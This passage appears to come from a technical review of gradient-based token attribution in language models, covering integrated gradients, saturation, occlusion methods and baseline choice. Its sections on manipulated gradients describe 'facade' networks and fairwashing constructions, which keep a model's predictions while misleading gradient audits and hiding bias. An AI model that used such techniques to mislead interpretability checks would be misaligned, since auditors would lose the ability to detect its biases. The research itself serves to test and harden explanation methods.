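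The difference in ranking is better evidence than the difference in size. A gradient measures change per unit of embedding, while integrated gradients also multiply by the distance covered, so their sizes are comparable only if the plain gradient is multiplied by the embedding too. Even the ranking rests on two sentences and an intuition about English. The experiment did not test how far the probability of "than" would fall if "more" were replaced with another word.

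More recent work on transformers also supports summing gradients along a path. *GrAInS* compared plain gradients, averages of gradients at randomly perturbed embeddings, and integrated gradients. It reports that integrated gradients gave the most reliable scores, both for language models and for models that also take images.

### Integrated gradients

Let e be the sequence of token embeddings for a text, and let e′ be a baseline, a reference input with the same number of positions. The straight path between them consists of the points e′ + α(e − e′) for α from 0 to 1. All the tokens move together, so at α = 0.5 every position is halfway between its baseline and its actual embedding. The integrated gradients score of the token at position i is

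IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) dα

where gᵢ(α) is the gradient of the output f at position i when the whole text is at point α. In words, the score is the inner product of the token's total movement with its average gradient along the path.

The scores of all the tokens add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. To prove this, let φ(α) be the output at point α. By the chain rule,

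φ′(α) = Σᵢ (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · gᵢ(α)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is f(e) − f(e′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(e) − f(e′)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness. It holds for any baseline, despite the sharp corners of ReLUs. They recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output itself.

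The 2017 paper also turns the complaint about saturation into a formal requirement, Sensitivity. Suppose that an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs. Then that feature must receive a non-zero score. The plain gradient can fail this test even for a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradients score of 1, the full change in output. Completeness always implies Sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the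 full change in output.

A program approximates the integral by averaging over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the average within 5 per cent of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, m is too small. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 points in its examples and suggests judging the discrepancy against the size of the output. With a single point at the end of the path and an all-zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input, so *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) treats that method as a special case of integrated gradients.

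In the two-word model, "great good" has embeddings 4 and 2, and the probability of a positive review is 0.9975. With both embeddings at zero, it is 0.5. At point α on the path from zero to these embeddings, the logit is 6α, and the gradient for both words is the slope of the sigmoid at 6α. The average gradient over the path is (0.9975 − 0.5)/6, or 0.0829. Multiplying this average by each word's embedding gives that word's score.

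| Score for "great good" | "great" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.0099 | 0.0049 | 0.0148 |
| Fall in probability when only this embedding becomes zero | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.332 | 0.166 | 0.498 |

Integrated gradients account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9975, while gradient times input accounts for only 3 per cent of it. Averaging the gradient over 20 points gives a sum of 0.460, which is 7.5 per cent too low. With 50 points, the shortfall is 3 per cent.

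Both methods score "great" exactly twice as high as "good", so summing along the path does not change the ranking of the words here. This is because the gradients at the two positions stay equal along the path, and only their shared size changes. In a deep network, their relative sizes can also change. In the camera photograph, the pixels on the camera had the largest gradients when the image was dark, and the region above the camera gained importance as the image grew brighter.

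A straight line is only one of many paths from the baseline to the text, and each can give different scores, though the scores always have the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If two features play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal scores, and no other single path guarantees this. But the straight line can give odd scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line, so it gets the full score of 1. x₂ gets 0, even though setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all the orders in which the features could switch from baseline to input, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other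 "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients can therefore also give zero to a token that the output depends on, as they do to x₂ here.

The path can also be flat from end to end. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a ReLU that stays off all the way from the baseline to the input. Every gradient on the path is zero, so the score is zero, although a slightly larger input might switch the unit on. A zero score is reasonable if the goal is to explain how the output changes between the baseline and the input, because it doesn't change. But the score is useless for predicting the effect of swapping in a token beyond the flat region.

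### Redundant tokens and single deletions

It may seem simpler to delete each token in turn, run the model again and do without gradients. Saturation can mislead this method as well. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a small network that computes

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

when a and b are not negative. At a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting a to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1, and the same goes for b. The gradient is zero for both inputs, because the output is flat wherever the sum exceeds 1. Gradients and single deletions agree that neither input matters, yet setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

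A film review that contains both "superb" and "magnificent" could have the same structure, if either word is enough for the classifier to call it positive. The leave-one-out effect of each word would be zero. Deleting both would reveal the dependence, but the researcher would have to think of trying that pair. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and about a million possible sets of tokens to delete.

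Integrated gradients divide the output equally between the two inputs. On the path from zero, a = b = α, so the output is 2α until α = ½ and 1 afterwards. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input gets a score of ½.

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, gives the same answer in a single backward pass. It compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. At a unit with a nonlinear response, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with the total change in the unit's output divided by the total change in its input. Here the sum a + b rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½, and each input gets 1 × ½.

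Sundararajan and colleagues object that these ratios depend on how a network is built. They construct two networks that compute the same output for every input but receive different DeepLIFT scores. Gradients and sums of gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients solve the saturation problem, but point out that accurate integrals take more computation and that the results can still be highly misleading. For min(a, b), their refined rule gives credit to both inputs, whereas integrating gradients along the straight path gives credit only to the smaller one.

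The two-word model has a milder form of redundancy. The effects of setting each word to zero on its own add up to only 0.132, while setting both to zero lowers the probability by 0.498, because either word alone keeps the sigmoid near its upper end. The integrated gradients scores reflect this joint effect, but neither score is the effect of a single edit. The earlier DeepLIFT paper also noted that, under a sigmoid, each input's score shrinks as redundant inputs are added. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets 0.5, but if both are 100, each gets only 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the logit, where x₁ gets 100 in both cases.

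### The path integral and the swap estimate

Integrated gradients and the swap estimate are closely related. Suppose that the baseline is itself a text and differs from the actual text in one token. All the other embeddings stay still, their scores are zero, and completeness assigns the whole difference to the token that changes. For a swap from an old token to a new one,

f(new text) − f(old text) = (w_new − w_old) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt

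where gᵢ(t) is the gradient at position i when its embedding has covered a fraction t of the straight line between the two tokens. This is exact, however strongly the output curves. The swap estimate replaces the integral with gᵢ(0), the gradient at the old token. It is therefore a one-point approximation of a path integral, and it is accurate to the extent that the gradient at the start is close to the average over the line.

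When "great" is swapped for "dull" in "great good", the gradient of the probability is 0.00247 at the start of the path and 0.25 at the end, and it averages 0.0829 along the way. The embedding moves by −6, so the exact effect is −6 × 0.0829, or −0.4975. The swap estimate uses only the gradient at the start and gives −0.0148. Using the gradient at the midpoint gives −0.271, and averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal parts of the path gives −0.4977.

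However, finding the effect of one swap doesn't require an integral. Running the model on "dull good" gives the exact answer in one forward pass, while the five-point average takes five forward and five backward passes. The swap estimate was appealing because one gradient covers every possible replacement, and that advantage is lost when each replacement needs its own path.

A path is more useful when several tokens differ from the baseline and a researcher wants to divide the total effect among them. The scores then no longer equal the effects of individual swaps. The probability rises by 0.980 from the baseline "dull dull" to "great good", and integrated gradients assign 0.588 of that rise to "great" and 0.392 to "good". But replacing only "great" with "dull" lowers the probability by 0.498, and replacing only "good" lowers it by 0.117.

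By the same identity, the exact effect of replacing a token's embedding with zeros is an integral along the line from the token to zero. Gradient times input approximates this integral using only the gradient at the token, with the sign reversed. The error bound for swaps applies here too, with the embedding's length as the distance. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, use this approximation to decide which image tokens a vision-language model can discard. They caution that zeroing a token in place differs from removing it, because removal can change how the model distributes attention over the remaining tokens.

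Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested a path between two real texts in OpenAI's GPT-2 small to find the connections inside the model that produce a prediction. In one pair, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet". The older method scores each connection with a swap estimate, which multiplies the difference between its activations on the two texts by a gradient taken at the first text. Hanna and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at five blends of the two texts' embeddings. They note that such blends are possible "only in embedding (not string) space".

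To test the scores, they kept the top connections and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the second text. With a good selection, the model should still behave as it does on the first text. On subject–verb agreement, selections based on one gradient failed completely until they included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, a failure that averaging the gradients avoided. On naming the country of a capital city, averaging restored at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance at every size tested. On a task about who receives an object, both methods reached only about 60 per cent when scored by a logit difference, while selections based on measured effects quickly exceeded 80 per cent.

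The averaged scores also correlated more closely with the measured effects of replacing each connection's activation, with coefficients above 0.8 in every task, but their errors were not consistently smaller. One possible reason is that the identity applies to the input embeddings that move along the path, not to the effect of changing one internal connection while the rest of the model processes the original text. The experiment is good evidence that a single gradient can miss important parts of a transformer, but it does not measure how well a path predicts a token swap.

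Their work includes another case in which a single gradient fails, even without saturation. The output can be the divergence between the model's predictions on an altered text and on the original. This divergence is zero at the original text and positive elsewhere, so its gradient at the original text is zero for every token and every connection. The first-order estimate of any change's effect is therefore zero, although gradients further along the path are not.

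### The defence of inputs that are not valid data

An integrated gradients path for text runs through interpolated embeddings that match no token. Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same problem with a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. The network takes one-hot vectors for the types of atoms and bonds, and scaling these vectors down produces inputs that describe no molecule.

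Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the scaled inputs are still valid for the network because its operations treat all inputs as continuous numbers, not as discrete zeros and ones. The scaled entries also stay between 0 and 1, so the researchers do not expect them to be unusual inputs for the network. This carries over to text because multiplying a one-hot vector by α also multiplies its embedding by α. The researchers speculate that the method works because the network's ReLUs switch on one after another as the input grows from the baseline, so the path includes most of the events that contribute to the final output.

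In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues argue separately for all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text. A black image is a valid image with nothing in it, but they concede that a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid text. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector is the limiting case of a word that carries no information. They report no measurements of embedding lengths to support this.

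The first of these arguments is correct but limited. The network does compute an output at every point on the path, and completeness guarantees that the scores add up. But training never included inputs between tokens, so the network may not behave there as it does on text. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about the Shapley–Shubik method, which mixes input and baseline features in combinations that may be unlike anything in the training data and could therefore distort the scores. Critics who accept only real edits as evidence apply the same objection to interpolated embeddings.

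### Flat stretches still contribute

Integrated gradients are supposed to work because most of the score comes from the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this on three image classifiers, using 2,500 images and an all-zero baseline. They split each path at the first point where the logit had covered 90 per cent of the difference between its values at the baseline and the image, then calculated a separate score for each part.

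By completeness, the scores from the second part must add up to only 10 per cent of the difference. But pixel scores can be positive or negative, so large ones can cancel out. To measure their overall size, the researchers compared the lengths of the two vectors of scores.

| Network | Point where the logit has covered 90% | Length of flat-part scores relative to the first part | Cosine similarity of first part to full scores | Cosine similarity of flat part to full scores |
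|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the flat part of the path contributed more than the part where the output rose, and the full scores more closely resembled the flat part's scores. Even with the split at 99 per cent, the flat part's scores were larger in Inception-v3 and slightly larger in ResNet-50. Individual gradients are smaller in the flat part, but they add up because it takes up most of the path.

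This happens because the output is flat along the path but not necessarily in every direction. If the output does not change as α grows, the products of each pixel's gradient and its movement add up to zero, though each product can still be large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the problem differently, as near-zero derivatives on long stretches of the path that weaken the scores of important features. But a stretch where every derivative is zero adds nothing to any score, so it does no harm. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradients stay well above zero where the output is constant.

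Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the scores from the first part of the path. These scores add up to 90 per cent of the difference in output, so completeness still holds approximately. To compare the versions, they blacked out pixels from highest score to lowest and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of model output. A larger area means the ranking separates important from unimportant pixels better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the first part alone, 0.249 with the whole path and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The three versions ranked in the same order for the other two networks. The first part's scores also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the images.

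They advise anyone who uses integrated gradients to plot the output along the path before trusting the scores. That seems especially sensible for text, which they did not test. Split IG stops at the first point where the output reaches the threshold, but in the LSTM experiment the curves moved around before they settled, so an output could cross 90 per cent early, fall back and rise again later. Flat stretches do occur on such paths in transformers. For one connection in GPT-2, *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found gradients near zero in the first and last fifths of a straight path between two sets of activations.

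Later methods replace the cut-off with weights. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path, so a point where the output is constant contributes nothing. In one example, 31 of 50 sample points fall in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still finds a flat start, a rapid change and a plateau when averaging over 100 images. Its method divides each change in output among the pixels, using weights that stay nearly equal unless some gradients are large. Under small changes to the image, the resulting scores are on average about 47 times more stable than those of the next-best method. On tests that depend only on how pixels are ranked, the method's average lead is 0.44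 per cent.

A flat stretch of the path can hold information about what matters, contrary to what these weighting schemes assume. In the two-word model, the embeddings in "good dull" are 2 and −2, so the logit is zero at every point on the path from an all-zero baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients of the logit give 2 to "good" and −2 to "dull", while a method that weights by changes in output gives both words zero. Split IG relies on 90 per cent of the difference in output, which is zero here. Yet replacing "dull" with a mask token whose embedding is zero would raise the logit by 2, as its ordinary score implies.

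## The view that only real edits to the text carry meaning

Some researchers reject gradients as evidence about text. They argue that a model's output at a vector that matches no text is irrelevant to what the model does with text, and that summing many such outputs along a path does not help. They accept only evidence from real edits, where researchers change the text, run the model again and compare the outputs. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) takes the strongest position. It argues that researchers should analyse language classifiers only at inputs with a non-zero probability of occurring, and that explanations should not rely on gradients. Harbecke's master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), gives the full argument and adds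 a qualification.

### Text as isolated points

Harbecke starts with the set S of all embedded texts. Texts have a maximum length in practice, and shorter ones are padded with zeros to reach it, so every text is a point in the same space. S is finite, so its points are all at least some minimum distance apart, and every text has a neighbourhood that contains no other text.

Let p(x) be the probability that an input x occurs in the data for a task. Every input comes from a text, so p(x) is zero everywhere outside S, including the rest of the small neighbourhood around a text. A gradient describes infinitesimal changes to a text's input, and these all lead to inputs with zero probability. Harbecke concludes that the gradient describes meaningless behaviour, because the model can never receive those inputs.

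The thesis contrasts text with images, where a small change to a picture gives another sensible picture. But stored images are isolated points too, because their pixel values are whole numbers. If gradients were meaningless just because the points between real inputs have zero probability, image gradients would be meaningless as well. The two cases differ in the distance between neighboring inputs. One step in a pixel value is so small that the gradient usually predicts its effect well, while the nearest other token may be too far away for that. So the argument shows that token gradients need further supporting evidence, but not that they can never be informative.

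Harbecke similarly concedes that if the function is well regularised, which roughly means that it does not change abruptly, its behaviour close to a text may indicate its behaviour further away. But researchers have to check this before they use gradients. The same condition appears in the error bound for swap estimates, which is smaller when the output curves less between the two tokens.

### Replacing words with likely alternatives

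Harbecke and Alt propose a method called OLM, which combines occlusion (hiding part of an input to measure its effect) with language modelling. Deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical text, and the output may change for that reason alone. OLM instead replaces the word with others that a language model considers likely in the same place, and averages the classifier's output over them. The score of the word at position i is

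rᵢ = f(x) − Σᵥ p(v | rest of x) · f(x with v at position i)

where f is the classifier's probability for the class in question and p(v | rest of x) is the language model's probability for the word v. In their experiments, Harbecke and Alt drew 100 replacements for each word from BERT.

One of the thesis's examples is the review "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labels positive with a probability of 98 per cent. Although "glum" is a negative word, OLM gives it a positive score because many likely replacements are worse. In 26 of the 100 samples, BERT replaced it with "bad", and the probability of a positive review fell to 0.3 per cent. The full stop scores zero because BERT chose a full stop every time. Harbecke considers this correct, because a word that the context makes almost certain adds hardly any information.

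To compare OLM with other methods, Harbecke and Alt scored every word in three sets of test sentences, using classifiers based on RoBERTa. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and CoLA contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Harbecke and Alt calculated the correlation between two methods' scores within each sentence and averaged it over all sentences.

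| Method compared with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Replacing it with the token for unknown words | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Absolute value of the gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A variant called OLM-S measures how much the output varies across the replacements, regardless of the original word. This is closer to what the size of a gradient might indicate, and its correlations with the absolute gradient are slightly higher, at 0.35, 0.37 and 0.29.

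Harbecke suggests the low correlations could mean that gradients fail to capture the discrete nature of text. The table supports this only weakly. Integrated gradients use many points that match no text, yet they correlate with OLM far better than gradient times input, which uses the gradient at the text itself. Methods based on real edits also disagree with one another, especially on CoLA.

None of these gradient scores estimates what OLM measures. An OLM score is the average effect of many swaps, so the matching linear estimate is gᵢ·(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the average embedding of the replacements, weighted by their probabilities. Gradient times input uses a zero vector instead of ē. The experiment shows that common gradient scores are poor substitutes for OLM, but it does not test this linear estimate.

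OLM has its own difficulties. BERT mostly writes grammatical sentences, so on CoLA it tends to repair bad sentences and leave good ones intact. It changed the ungrammatical "John paid me against the book" to "John pushed me against the book". Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently, the average word score was 0.275 for ungrammatical sentences and only 0.038 for grammatical ones. OLM also replaces one word at a time, so it cannot properly assess a construction such as "good … but … glum", in which two of the words help determine the third. Restricting the evidence to real texts therefore doesn't settle how important a word is, because the answer still depends on which texts the researcher compares.

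### Scores that depend on the position of zero

Gradient times input also depends on where the zero point of the embedding space lies, which a model's outputs on text do not determine. This weakness may help explain why the method is almost unrelated to OLM.

In the earlier two-word model, for example, adding 10 to every embedding and subtracting 20 from the logit changes no output on text. Subtracting 3 from every embedding and adding 6 to the logit also changes no output on text, but it reverses the sign of one score.

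| "great good" | Original model | Embeddings plus 10 | Embeddings minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient at either position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, "great" | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, "good" | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| Swap estimate, "great" to "dull" | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Gradient times input gives "great" twice the score of "good" in the original model, but only a slightly higher score after the embeddings increase by 10. When the embeddings decrease by 3, it makes "good" seem to count against a positive review. The estimated effects of swapping words are the same in each case.

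The same thing is possible in a full-sized transformer that uses position vectors. Adding a constant vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves their sums unchanged. In models that also use the embedding matrix to compute output logits, the shift adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixel values between 0 and 1, then made a copy for values between −1 and 0 and adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients, but gradient times input produces different maps for them, as do integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

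Using a black image as the baseline solved the problem for this shift, because black changed from 0 to −1 along with everything else. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image, because the black baseline lacked the pattern. For text, these results favour baselines made of real tokens, which shift with the rest of the vocabulary. With "dull dull" as the baseline, integrated gradients of the logit give 6 to "great" and 4 to "good" in all three versions of the two-word model. With an all-zero baseline, the scores vary between versions and equal those from gradient times input.

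### Models that agree on every text

Shifting the embeddings does not change swap estimates. But the estimates can still differ between two models that use the same embeddings and give the same output for every text, because the models can have different gradients.

Let x and y be the embeddings at the two positions in the original two-word model, so that the logit is x + y. Now consider the function

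q(x) = (x − 4)(x − 2)(x + 2)

which is zero at the embeddings of all three tokens. A model with the logit x + y − q(x)/6 therefore gives the same output as the original for all nine texts. But the slope of q at "great" is 12, so the gradient at the first position of "great good" is 1 − 12/6, or −1 instead of 1.

| Swap at the first position | Actual change in logit, both models | Swap estimate, original model | Swap estimate, altered model |
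|---|---|---|---|
| "great" to "good" | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| "great" to "dull" | −6 | −6 | +6 |

The altered model's gradient points the wrong way for both swaps, yet no test on text could distinguish the two models. The same construction works for any vocabulary. Each text is separated from all others in embedding space, so one can always add a smooth function that is zero at the text, has any desired slope there, and returns to zero before it reaches another text.

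*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a related theorem for data on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. For any classifier and any target gradients, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface and has gradients close to the targets, with an average squared error of at most d/D after suitable rescaling. This is possible because the outputs on the surface determine the slope along it but not at right angles to it. Text is the extreme case, because a set of isolated points has zero dimensions, so the outputs at those points don't determine the slope in any direction.

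Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score changes no decision. The gradient before the final sigmoid is now 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes the 0.9 for gender look negligible. Anders and colleagues recommend keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of the data. Because texts are isolated points, this would remove the whole gradient unless the researcher counts some directions between texts as part of the surface.

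Two models can give the same probabilities at every point in the input space and still have different logit gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can change their gradients in any way without changing the probabilities or their gradients. Differentiating a probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids this particular ambiguity. The paper also raises the open question of why the gradients of trained networks look so orderly when they could have almost any structure.

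### Deliberately altered gradients

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built language classifiers with misleading gradients. They started with ordinary classifiers based on BERT and trained a smaller network, which they call a facade, to give every label about the same probability while having large gradients at irrelevant tokens. They then merged the two networks layer by layer and added their outputs. The original network determines the merged model's predictions, while the facade dominates its gradients.

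The merged models made the same predictions as the originals for 99 per cent of film reviews and 98 per cent of sentence pairs. When the facade targeted the first word, that word had the highest gradient score in 99.5 per cent of reviews, up from 8.3 per cent. The method could also hide bias. The researchers trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. In the original model, the gradient scores of pronouns such as "he" and "her" were 15 per cent above those of the average token. In the merged model, their scores were 56 per cent below average.

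HotFlip, which uses gradients to find damaging replacements, also became less effective. It could change the original classifier's label with a single replacement in 31.7 per cent of reviews. With the facade that targeted the first word, it needed two replacements to change the label in a similar share.

Integrated gradients were much harder to manipulate. After the merger, the first word had the highest score in 2.8 per cent of reviews, up from 2.2 per cent. The share rose to 47.8 per cent only when Wang and colleagues also trained the original network to have small gradients. A likely reason for this resistance is that the facade's output barely differs between the baseline and the text, so its slopes largely cancel when added up along the path. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to the fact that integrated gradients give equal scores to models with equal outputs on all inputs, but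 plain gradients have that property too.

### Gradients after ordinary training

An obvious reply is that nobody trains a normal model to have misleading gradients. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case stress test. Two models could agree on text and have opposite gradients, but this does not mean that ordinary training produces such pairs.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tested pairs of classifiers that had not been manipulated. The two classifiers in each pair started from the same pre-trained network, learned from the same data and gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. For each text, the paper took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores in each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number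 in at least one. It also compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers were still random.

| Method | Average overlap between two trained classifiers | Average overlap between a trained and an untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SHAP uses no gradients and measures the output with different combinations of tokens hidden. It too gives different scores for the two trained classifiers, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in how they respond to altered texts. The gradient scores are also far from arbitrary, since two random quarters of the tokens would overlap by only about 14 per cent. However, the gradient norm's top tokens are no more similar between two trained classifiers than between a trained and an untrained one, so they seem to depend mainly on the pre-trained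 network that all the classifiers share and very little on what the final layers have learned about the task.

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, give a theoretical reason to expect gradients to be partly arbitrary. In two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, training hardly changes the part of the gradient perpendicular to that subspace, so this part stays close to its random starting value. They prove that these parts are almost certain to be nearly uncorrelated between two separately trained networks. In a set of film reviews, each represented by 32,000 numbers, about 6,000 directions accounted for almost all the variation, so gradients could be close to random in the other 26,000 or so.

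This randomness adds to the gradient norm, but it drops out of the swap estimate if both texts lie in the subspace, because the difference between them then has no component at right angles to the subspace. Melamed and Caruana try to avoid the randomness by training several classifiers and selecting words whose gradients are not too large and point in similar directions in all of them. For one negative review, this method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the largest gradients were on neutral words. One review is not enough to establish how well the method works.

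### Behaviour between tokens

Another reply disputes the claim that a model's behaviour between tokens is meaningless. Transformers consist of continuous operations, and Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found that trained language models respond sensibly to inputs that no text can produce. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 questions containing blends of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" grew. When they put a blend in the gap in "Alice bought some … at the", the model made predictions that would suit an ordinary noun, whatever the proportions of the blend.

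They also reduced the weight of whole tokens in the model's attention, as if each token lasted less than one step. When asked how many fruits were mentioned in a sentence containing "apple" four times, Llama 3 answered 4, 3, 2 or 1 as the weight fell. Llama 2, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-3 also responded sensibly to inputs that lie between those ordinary text can produce.

These results are evidence against treating the space between tokens as noise, but they do not show that the output changes linearly. When Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the blend's most common colour, its answer changed from red to green to yellow as the blend moved away from "apples". A gradient taken at "apples" might show that green is becoming more likely without indicating that yellow comes later.

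Smoothness is also not enough to make a gradient reliable. The altered two-word model is a polynomial and therefore smooth, yet its swap estimates have the wrong sign. Low curvature is what limits such errors. For the swap from "great" to "good", the estimate is +2 and the true change is −2, over a distance of 2. By the error bound, the curvature must reach at least 2 somewhere in between, whereas the original model's logit has no curvature. To defend token gradients on grounds of smoothness, researchers would therefore have to measure how much a transformer's output curves between real tokens, which the experiments with blended embeddings did not do.

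### Paths between real texts

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply, without assuming low curvature, that a quantity can be meaningful for text even if it is computed at points that match no text. The gradients along a path between two real texts add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those texts. In the altered two-word model, the gradient starts at −1 at "great", rises to 2.56 and ends at −3 at "dull". Its average is exactly 1, as in the original model, so the integral gives the correct change of −6.

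This defence covers only the total. When several tokens change, how the total is divided among them depends on the model's behaviour between texts. On the path from "dull dull" to "great good", the original model's logit rises by 10, with 6 attributed to "great" and 4 to "good". Adding q(x)·y/12 to that logit changes no output on any text, because q(x) is zero for every token. But it changes the attributions to 4 for "great" and 6 for "good", reversing their ranking.

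Discretized path methods move the path closer to real tokens, though most of its points still match none. Examples appear in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024). These methods can also make the sum of the scores less accurate. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests, it typically missed the true difference in output by 30 to 110 per cent with the 2021 method and by 15 to 31 per cent with their own.

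## The view that the gradient measures local sensitivity and nothing more

A more cautious reading avoids the dispute over what happens between tokens. On this view, a token gradient is the rate at which the model's output on one text would change if the token vectors moved slightly. That rate is a mathematical fact about the model, whether or not the moved vectors match any text, and it is not a prediction about edited text. The altered two-word model, whose gradient points the wrong way for both swaps, is not a counterexample, because its logit does fall as the embedding of "great" increases slightly.

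In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) base a family of token scores on this kind of sensitivity. They describe the scores as holding "in the linear neighborhood of the input", but also test them by removing whole tokens.

### The largest effect of a small shift

The scores start from y, the vector of d numbers that the model's last layer produces at the final position. Multiplying y by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives the logits for the next token. The Jacobian for the token at position i is the matrix

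Jᵢ = ∂y/∂eᵢ

Each entry of the Jacobian Jᵢ is the rate at which one coordinate of y changes with one coordinate of the token's embedding. If the embedding shifts by a small vector δ, y changes by about Jᵢδ.

Computing the whole matrix takes d backward passes. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and measure only movement along it. The influence of token i is

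‖vᵀJᵢ‖

If v is constant, vᵀJᵢ is the gradient gᵢ of the output f = v·y, so the influence is a gradient norm and takes only one backward pass to compute. In one example, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

To see what the norm means, suppose that δ can point in any direction but has a length of at most ε. To first order, the output changes by

gᵢ·δ = ‖gᵢ‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

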